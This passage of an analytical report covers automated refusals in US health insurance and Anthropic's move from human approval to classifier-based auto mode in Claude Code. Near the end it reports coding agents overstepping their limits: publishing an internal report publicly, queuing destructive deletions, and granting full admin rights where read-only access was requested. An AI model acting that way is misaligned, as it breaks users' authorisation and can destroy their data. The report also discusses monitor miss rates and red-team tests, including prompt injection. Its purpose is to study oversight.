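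InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* describes an investigation by the health news outlet STAT, which reported that UnitedHealth managers had set clinical staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the goal applied to a worker's average, a worker who gave one patient three extra days would have to cut nearly as many from other patients' stays. Staff could read every file carefully and still have little room to disagree with the prediction.

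The families' complaint also alleges that the algorithm has a 90% error rate, based on the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. But the complaint states that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to do so. The error rate for people who don't appeal could be very different.

Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward* reports that in February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but kept those for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports that the plan documents had said clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. In the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the families argue that they paid premiums partly for this promised review. If a jury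 agreed, UnitedHealth could lose even if the nH Predict algorithm were usually right, so the court may never need to settle how accurate it is.

In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records, including records on whether it designed the technology to override doctors' clinical judgement, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. In August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence, and they had not yet filed motions on whether the case could cover other patients. The allegation that the algorithm replaced doctors remains unproven.

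Separately from the lawsuit, a Senate subcommittee found in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's insurance arm had refused 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. According to NFP, an insurance broker, the subcommittee also found that AI-based claims software contributed to a surge in refusals among the largest insurers. The timing fits, but an insurer could also have doubled its refusals by tightening its policies without any software. The subcommittee's documents reveal more about motive. CEPR, a think tank critical of private Medicare plans, quotes the record of a 2022 meeting at another insurer, CVS, in which the financial losses from reducing prior authorisation were described as "too large to move forward".

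### Medicare suppliers paid from avoided spending

Prior authorisation requires a doctor to get the insurer's approval before treatment for the insurer to pay. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, had long required it for only a few services. On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, began a pilot called WISeR in six states. It covers procedures that CMS considers vulnerable to waste, such as steroid injections for back pain. Six technology companies assess the requests with the help of AI. If a doctor treats a patient without requesting approval, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

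The companies' pay makes the conflict of interest unusually easy to see. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a company earns a share of what Medicare would have spent when it refuses a request that does not meet Medicare's rules. By contrast, Medicare pays its usual contractors for the cost of their reviews, according to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). EFF, a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records about WISeR, says companies can receive up to 20% of the savings. At that rate, a company would earn $200 for refusing a $1,000 procedure and nothing for approving it. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, from a campaigner against the programme, puts the maximum at 25% and quotes CMS's actuary warning of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

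CMS anticipated the problem and added safeguards. A clinician must confirm each refusal, and doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like. The company loses its payment if a resubmission or an appeal succeeds, and it pays for all the extra reviews. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payment or remove a company from the programme.

One of these safeguards looks weak. According to the records EFF obtained, a low quality score reduces a company's payments by only 5–10%. The company could make up for a 10% cut with about 11% more lasting refusals, so the threat of removal probably matters more.

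Early results were poor, although some of the problems had little to do with whose interests the system served. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters in which CMS challenged four of the six companies during the first three months. CMS asked one company, Virtix Health, about "denial patterns that raise questions". Another, Genzeon, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter; it took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. A third, Zyter, said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review. The released records contain no reply from Virtix, but the company's *WISeR Model* states that technology alone never declines a request.

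EFF reports that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in those three months and that Virtix refused more than it approved. According to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, the company in Texas approved about 62% of requests at first and 84% after further review, so it reversed more than half of its initial refusals. Some of those requests may have lacked a document the first time.

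A high refusal rate does not prove that a system serves someone other than the patient. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) shows that traditional Medicare refused 22.9% of prior authorisation requests in 2024, before any company earned a share of the savings. Medicare Advantage insurers, which profit from refusals, refused 7.7%. These insurers require approval for many more kinds of care, so many of the requests they approve may be routine.

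Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six WISeR states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% and other targeted services by 19.5%, relative to the other states. Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. A system that stopped only unnecessary injections could produce the same fall as one that stopped needed ones. Telling the two apart would take an independent review of randomly chosen refusals.

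Opponents have not stopped WISeR so far. In May 2026 GAO, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that CMS should have submitted the programme's founding notice to Congress before it took effect. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a repeal. A House committee approved a ban on funding the programme, but the bill stalled. A temporary spending law keeps WISeR running until 11 December 2026, and CMS plans to continue it until the end of 2031.

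### How few appeals hide errors

Most of what insurers learn about wrongful refusals comes from appeals. KFF reports that Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of these refusals, or about 470,000, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those. So appeals corrected about 380,000 refusals, while 3.6 million went unchallenged.

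The refusals that nobody appealed were probably correct more often than those that were appealed. But if only 20% of the unappealed refusals were wrong, that would still leave about 730,000 mistakes uncorrected, nearly twice as many as appeals corrected. On that assumption, an insurer that counted only successful appeals as errors would report an error rate of 9% when the true rate was 27%.

Appeal rates are a poor measure of quality, as the differences between insurers show. Patients and doctors appealed 19.9% of refusals at CVS but only 1.6% at Kaiser, which generally runs its own hospitals. The share of appeals that succeeded ranged from 51.0% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene.

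Appeals are also a weak check on WISeR. DLA Piper (2026) explains that a provider can appeal only after performing the refused service and submitting a claim for it. Few clinics will want to give a patient an expensive implant after Medicare has indicated that it won't pay. If nobody appeals, the company keeps its payment even if the refusal was wrong. Resubmission is easier, but it helps only if the doctor has time to persist. DLA Piper also notes that CMS once paid auditors a share of what they recovered, which led to many refusals and a large backlog of appeals.

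### Laws that require a clinician to refuse care

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified professional must make that decision, and any software used must take the patient's own medical history into account. California already required clinicians to make refusals on these grounds, so the law mainly clarified that the requirement still applies when insurers use AI.

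Other states followed in 2025 with different wording.

| Law | In force from | Main limit on refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Texas SB 815 | September 2025 | An automated system may not make the refusal, "wholly or partly" |
| Maryland HB 820 | October 2025 | AI may not deny, delay or change care, or replace the clinician's role |
| Nebraska LB 77 | January 2026 | AI may not be the only basis for a refusal |
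| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director must review each refusal and use independent judgement |

The wording of these rules matters in cases like PxDx. An insurer might argue that a doctor's one-second signature satisfies Nebraska's rule because the software was not the only basis for the refusal. Arizona's requirement of independent judgement would be much harder to meet in a second. The Texas rule could apply even more widely if courts decide that a doctor who routinely follows a recommendation has let the system make part of the decision. European judges took a similar view of credit scores.

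State laws also leave large gaps because they generally do not bind Medicare Advantage plans or employers that pay for their workers' care directly. SB 1120 would therefore not help the families suing over nH Predict. Federal rules require a qualified clinician to review Medicare Advantage refusals based on medical necessity. In February 2024 CMS told these insurers that an algorithm could assist with a decision, but that the decision had to be based on the individual patient's circumstances.

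Congress has concentrated on speed and transparency. News India Times' *House Passes Rep. Ami Bera-Led Bipartisan Legislation To Improve Healthcare Access* (2026) reports that the House passed a bill on 2 December 2026 to standardise electronic prior authorisation in Medicare Advantage. The bill would let the health department set time limits, including for decisions made in real time. It still needs the Senate's approval.

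### Why software may approve but not refuse

These rules generally leave insurers free to automate approvals. Jeremy Friese, the founder of the WISeR company Humata Health, described the same arrangement in Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program's Lack of Details Worries Critics*. His company's computers can approve requests, but any they cannot approve go to a physician or nurse. In 2025 the large insurers similarly pledged to answer at least 80% of approvable electronic requests in real time by 2027, and to have medical professionals continue reviewing refusals.

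An insurer has good reason to fix software that wrongly approves treatments, because it pays for them. When the software wrongly refuses a treatment, the insurer saves money and the patient suffers, so the law requires a clinician to review refusals. This review addresses the fear that the software serves the insurer, because patients have less need to trust the insurer's motives, but they still have to trust the clinician, whom the insurer also pays.

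Requiring a clinician to review refusals also makes them more expensive, but only if the clinician spends time on them. At $150 an hour, a five-minute review costs $12.50, which might discourage an insurer from disputing a $60 test. A 1.2-second review costs 5 cents, which is too little to discourage the insurer.

Under this arrangement, software could in principle have decided up to 92% of Medicare Advantage requests in 2024 without refusing anyone, because insurers approved 48.7 million of 52.8 million in full. The arrangement can also protect patients when a system is not ready, as WISeR shows. A month before the launch, the Ohio company, Innovaccer, warned CMS that its software was unfinished. According to EFF, the company said it would automatically approve all requests until the software worked. That could have cost Medicare money, but automatic refusals would have left patients without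 care.

However, the line between approving and refusing is not always clear. KFF gives the example of an insurer that approves 10 of 14 requested therapy sessions. Predictions like nH Predict's raise the same difficulty, because approving two weeks of care may amount to refusing a third. Delay can have the same effect as a refusal. Hanson cites a survey of 16 Washington hospitals in which procedures that once took about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to be approved. Doctors may also learn which words on a form trigger automatic approval, which would bring back the overtreatment that prior authorisation is meant to prevent.

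### Workers managed by an algorithm

Perceived motives affect trust even when a system does nothing disloyal. Li and Bitterly found that workers trusted AI managers less because they perceived them as lacking benevolence. The researchers first interviewed 20 food delivery workers in Shenzhen, then surveyed 400 drivers in Shenzhen and Linyi. For half of the drivers, an algorithm assigned orders, fined late deliveries and decided whom to dismiss, without human involvement. The other half used the same app but also had human managers, who held daily check-ins, adjusted unfair assignments and helped drivers challenge penalties.

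Drivers with human managers may have trusted the arrangement more because they were treated better, so the survey alone cannot show how much perceived benevolence affected trust. Li and Bitterly therefore asked 400 American employees to imagine working for a delivery company under either an AI system or a human regional manager, with the same pay and monitoring. They still trusted the AI less. Further studies with more than 1,500 Americans found that the difference mattered most when workers wanted emotional support, and much less for routine matters such as requests for time off.

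Illness is closer to the first kind of situation, so patients might distrust an automated refusal even if it were correct and the insurer had nothing to gain. But the American participants only imagined their jobs, and none of these studies involved insurance.

The drivers trusted the combined system more when they could see the human managers at work, for instance when a manager publicly reversed an unfair penalty. This is a warning for lawmakers, because an insurer could use the same effect by putting a doctor's name on every refusal letter, which might reassure patients even if the doctor hadn't read anything.

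### Does the fear slow automation?

There is very little direct evidence that distrust slows the removal of human review. Li and Bitterly measured trust, not how quickly companies removed managers. Half the drivers they surveyed already worked under an algorithm that could dismiss them, so any distrust they felt had not kept a person in that decision. In a 2025 American Medical Association survey cited by Undark, 61% of physicians worried that AI would increase refusals of care they considered necessary. CMS still launched WISeR six months after announcing it, and doctors in the six states could not opt out if they wanted Medicare to pay for the procedures it covers.

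The fear seems to matter more when it reaches people who can change the rules. State legislatures have kept clinicians involved in refusals while letting software approve requests, which fits a worry about insurers' motives better than a general doubt about accuracy. The rule could also reflect the greater harm that a wrongful refusal does to a patient, which would justify it even if every insurer were loyal to its patients. Comparing states with and without these laws on how many refusals insurers' clinicians overturn, and how long they spend on each, would show whether the laws have changed the clinicians' work, but not whether fear of disloyalty was the reason for the change.

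## Coding agents: from approving each action to automatic checks

State laws require many American health insurers to involve a clinician in decisions to refuse care, but developers who use coding agents are much freer to choose how closely they check the work. A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and uses other programs to complete a programming task. Claude Code, a coding agent sold by the AI company Anthropic, used to need its user's approval for most actions that could change something. During 2026 Anthropic replaced that approval, in steps, with a check by a second AI model. It has published detailed figures on how people behaved before and during the change, though it was studying its own product.

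### What experienced users do differently

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Users could switch off approval requests for a whole session, which Anthropic calls full auto-approval. People who had run fewer than 50 sessions did this about 20% of the time, while those who had reached 750 sessions did it over 40% of the time.

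Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic counts interruptions per turn, the period between the agent starting and stopping work, which is typically about 45 seconds. Users with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

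Anthropic says the gradual rise in auto-approval suggests "a steady accumulation of trust". Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns also grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, without a jump each time Anthropic released a better model. This gives the claim some support, because it means improved ability is unlikely to be the only cause.

But people who use auto-approval may be relying on the agent for reasons other than trust. Anthropic notes that manual approval was the default, so some users may have taken a while to change a setting that never suited them. It also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks. Those need more correction, which would raise interruptions even if people supervised the agent just as before.

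The experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start, which a comparison of averages cannot rule out. The figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them the following February, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Suppose 20 of 100 new users auto-approve everything. If 15 of those 20 become heavy users, but only 20 of the other 80 do, 43% of heavy users will auto-approve everything even though nobody has changed their mind.

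The switch to auto-approval also does not easily explain the whole rise in interruptions. If people interrupted at one fixed rate in auto-approved sessions and another in the rest, those rates would have to be about 21% and 1% to produce the reported averages. Such a wide gap is possible, but harder tasks probably explain part of the rise. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

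### Approval fatigue

People may also give up manual approval because they are tired of being asked. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. It reported that users approved 93% of requests. By August they approved 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

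A high approval rate does not by itself prove that reviewers are careless. A perfect reviewer would approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. The fall in refusals from 7% to 3% could mean that users were paying less attention, or that the agent was proposing fewer bad commands.

Anthropic contrasts these figures with how users respond when Claude Code presents a plan before starting work: they reject 39% of plans. Users may well read plans more carefully, since a plan usually covers the whole task, while there can be hundreds of requests to run commands in a day. However, someone may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, without having seen any danger, so the two rates measure different judgements.

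Users' settings are better evidence that many people found the approval requests a nuisance. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without approval, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Some of these users may have trusted Claude Code, or worked in an isolated environment where a bad command does little harm, but others probably wanted to get on with their work.

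### How the automatic check works

In Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, a second model called the classifier reviews the agent's actions before they run. It is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

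Unlike Ericsson's software, which sent doubtful fault reports to people, auto mode often sends a doubtful action back to the agent, so a person may never hear about it.

Organisations can still require human approval for particular actions. According to *Choose a permission mode*, a page in Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, a rule telling the agent to ask a person applies in every mode. A company could, for example, require approval before the agent changes a customer database and leave the rest to the classifier. Auto mode also suspends the very broad rules that let almost any command through, so it adds a check for people who had written such rules.

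The automatic check can be unavailable. When Anthropic's servers cannot check an action, Claude Code in some configurations now asks the user or refuses it. Until Anthropic changed this in November, Claude Code fell back on a classifier built into the program (Anthropic, 2026).

### People who missed dangerous commands

Anthropic tested human approval by planting errors, the method Yin and colleagues proposed for keeping reviewers alert. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it caused no harm.

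The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The table shows how often they agreed.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%. Using both checks would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Human reviewers are most useful when they catch mistakes the software misses, which they rarely did in this experiment.

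The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as requests accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Approval fatigue would predict this fall, but part of it may arise because people who click quickly see more requests and so make up more of the later results.

Under the review condition, if a reviewer's catch rate is 13.6% rather than the 60% assumed for insurance clerks, expected losses must be more than four times as high before review is worthwhile. Many developers' approvals may have been little better than the 1.2-second reviews at Cigna.

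Auto mode probably does catch more dangerous commands than human reviewers, but the experiment probably doesn't show the exact size of the gap. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if it broke. Developers protecting their own systems might be more careful, and would know better which commands were out of place. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more attentive, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while a harmful command in real work can look routine. To match auto mode, developers would need to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did.

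A more serious gap is that Anthropic did not report how often auto mode blocked harmless commands in the experiment. A classifier could catch every dangerous command by blocking all commands, but it would be useless. Anthropic did report that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a customer, included a block, but not how many of those blocks were justified.

Auto mode could also change how much people ask of the agent. The testers let through 86% of dangerous commands and auto mode let through 11%, so auto mode's advantage would disappear if people gave agents enough extra work or access that the agents attempted about eight times as many dangerous commands. Anthropic reports a much smaller increase in output, with business customers who adopted auto mode completing about 25% more code changes, although customers who chose it may differ from the rest.

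### Real sessions and outside testers

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. The agent had done serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

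These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs in ordinary use. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. If Anthropic's systems also flag sessions in which the classifier stopped a harmful attempt, those sessions would add harmless cases to the auto mode group and lower its percentage, making auto mode look safer.

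Anthropic commissioned two outside organisations to attack the system. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and Apollo then tested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Overall, the share of attacks missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic says the 7% does not apply to ordinary use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted.

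The second organisation, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in a file is meant to give the agent new instructions. It made 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. When the same models ran without the automatic check, the average success rate was still only 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts. The check therefore had almost nothing left to prevent, and the test mainly shows that the models themselves resisted these attacks.

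Both organisations brought outside expertise, but Anthropic paid for their work and published the results in a post promoting its product. Anthropic also benefits when customers let agents run for longer, because many customers pay by use. But it has a strong reason to prevent disasters, since one caused by auto mode could drive customers away.

Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems a business runs on, because an 11% miss rate is too high where one error could destroy a company's data. People caught few dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. They may review better when they have to approve only a few important actions, but the experiment did not test this.

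### Objections to changing the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual plans and its Team plan for businesses. Vonk had chosen the mode for himself two months earlier. In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (2026), he says the new default differs from his own choice because it also applies to people who have never thought about it.

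This also limits what later usage figures can show. If most sessions now run in auto mode, that may only be because most people keep the default. The February figures had the same problem in reverse, because the default then kept new users on manual approval.

Ganglani (2026), in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules*, argues that the change may have loosened teams' safety settings without anyone approving it. The effect depends on how carefully a team had been reviewing commands. The change added a check for teams that approved everything without reading it, but it may have replaced a better one for teams that read each command closely. A team cannot learn from Anthropic's averages how carefully it reviewed commands, but it could find out by planting a few fake commands of its own.

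An earlier dispute was about what the agent should do when the user doesn't answer its question. Alders (2026), in *Claude Code*, criticises a version released on 1 July that let the agent carry on after 60 seconds without an answer. The release notes *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200* show that Anthropic made this optional and off by default two version numbers later. A user who is away from the computer has not agreed to anything, just as Michigan's claimants had not admitted fraud by failing to answer a questionnaire.

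### Why large organisations changed later

Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* reports that auto mode was first available to business customers on Team plans, if an administrator approved it. Anthropic extended it to Pro, a plan for individuals, in May. In June it became available through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but only to customers who switched it on (Anthropic, 2026). Large organisations lagged behind other customers mainly in getting auto mode as their default.

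| 2026 | Change to auto mode in Claude Code |
|---|---|
| March | Preview on Team plans, with an administrator's approval |
| May | Available on the Pro plan |
| June | Available through three outside cloud services, if switched on |
| 14 August | Default on Pro, Max and Team plans |
| By early November | Default on other plans too, in new versions |

Anthropic kept auto mode optional for Enterprise customers in August to give their administrators time to review it. An individual who dislikes the change can reverse it by pressing two keys, but an administrator may be responsible for hundreds of developers and for other people's data. Customers who use Claude through an outside cloud provider also depended on Anthropic making arrangements with that provider.

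The delay is weak evidence that large firms distrusted the automatic check, because Anthropic seems to routinely introduce big changes to existing Enterprise customers slowly. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Merges Claude Chat and Cowork for Enterprise Users* (2026) reports that Anthropic also left its merged chat and work product off at first for these customers, with a date for switching it on.

Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees, and Gusto adopted it because tired engineers were starting to bypass permission checks entirely. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) describes human approval as a bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. She wrote for Anthropic about customers it had selected, so these accounts show why some firms switched but not how common switching was.

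On 22 October, Anthropic said it would email Enterprise administrators before auto mode became their default in Claude Code. That change has since happened. By 2 December, the documentation listed auto mode as the starting mode for terminal sessions and for the VS Code editor from version 2.1.283 onwards, without the earlier restriction to certain plans. The exact date of the change is unclear, but Anthropic's changelog for 4 November already mentions a version later than 2.1.283. Administrators can still choose another mode or disable auto mode, so the new default is evidence of Anthropic's decision, not of how many companies were content with it.

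### What practitioners said they wanted

In *Agentic Business Process Management*, Vu, Klievtsova and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 people who manage business processes in a range of industries. The interviewees suggested a more orderly route to autonomy, in which agents would start with simple tasks and get more autonomy as trust grew. They thought agents could do low-risk work, such as preparing data, by themselves, but people should continue to oversee critical decisions. One participant objected to agents changing source systems or installing new applications on their own.

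None of the 22 participants had worked with such agents, so they based their expectations on older kinds of automation. Coding agents now routinely do some of what that participant ruled out. This does not make the participant wrong, because a company's accounting system is harder to repair than draft code.

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) found similar preferences among 289 American adults who had used AI. People who trusted an agent more also wanted it to do more, and many favoured letting it do much of a task while a person kept the final say. Participants were responding to imagined scenarios, and the survey could not show that trust caused them to want to delegate.

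Actual use only loosely follows the practitioners' plan. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Complex tasks are not always risky, but the practitioners expected simple work to come first. The most likely explanation is that a task with hundreds of steps is much harder to approve step by step. Experienced users may also take on more of the complex work. Anthropic used a model to make these estimates, and it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

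Programming may also be an unusually easy field in which to stop approving each action. Developers can run code to see whether it works, and can often restore an earlier version if it does not. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible. The company considers it an open question whether other fields will follow, because checking an answer in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort, so trust could grow more slowly.

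### Agents that exceed their authority

A coding agent can do harm while trying to complete the task its user gave it. Anthropic describes three cases inside the company in which auto mode stopped an agent. In one, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, so the agent tried to publish it on a public website. In another, the agent tried to shut down processes and queue deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control.

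In these cases, the agent had a legitimate goal but chose a method its user had not authorised. "Disloyal service" is a poor description of this, because nobody had designed the agent to serve a rival interest. A good record of completing tasks would not rule out such behaviour, since the agent might have completed all three tasks this way. Anthropic chose these examples to show the classifier succeeding, and did not say how many similar actions the classifier missed.

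Anthropic kept extending automation after these incidents. In October it announced it would make auto mode the default in most of its apps, and in November it offered software that can approve finished code. Its customers may have become more cautious, but its product launches are a poor measure of that.

### Approving finished code

Even when nobody approves individual commands, a colleague often reviews the finished change before it joins a company's main code. Anthropic's new service, Claude Ship, can take over part of this review. According to ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*, a team writes a policy stating which changes software may approve and which need a person. The article also reports that half of developers don't check AI-generated code because doing so takes longer than reviewing a colleague's.

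Anthropic says its Claude Code team more than doubled the number of changes it merged between June and September, while the share it later reversed fell by more than 40%. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have reversed 20% more changes. The team reverses a change only when somebody notices a problem, so the share reversed is a poor measure of undetected faults. Anthropic adds that the software was one layer of a broader review, so the results do not show how it would perform alone.

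The company warns that Claude Ship may miss bugs and security weaknesses. It advises most customers to begin in observe-only mode before requiring Claude Ship's approval to merge code. Similarly, İşbank's clerks saw suggestions for three months before the bank automated the assignments. A trial like this is informative only if people examine the changes properly.
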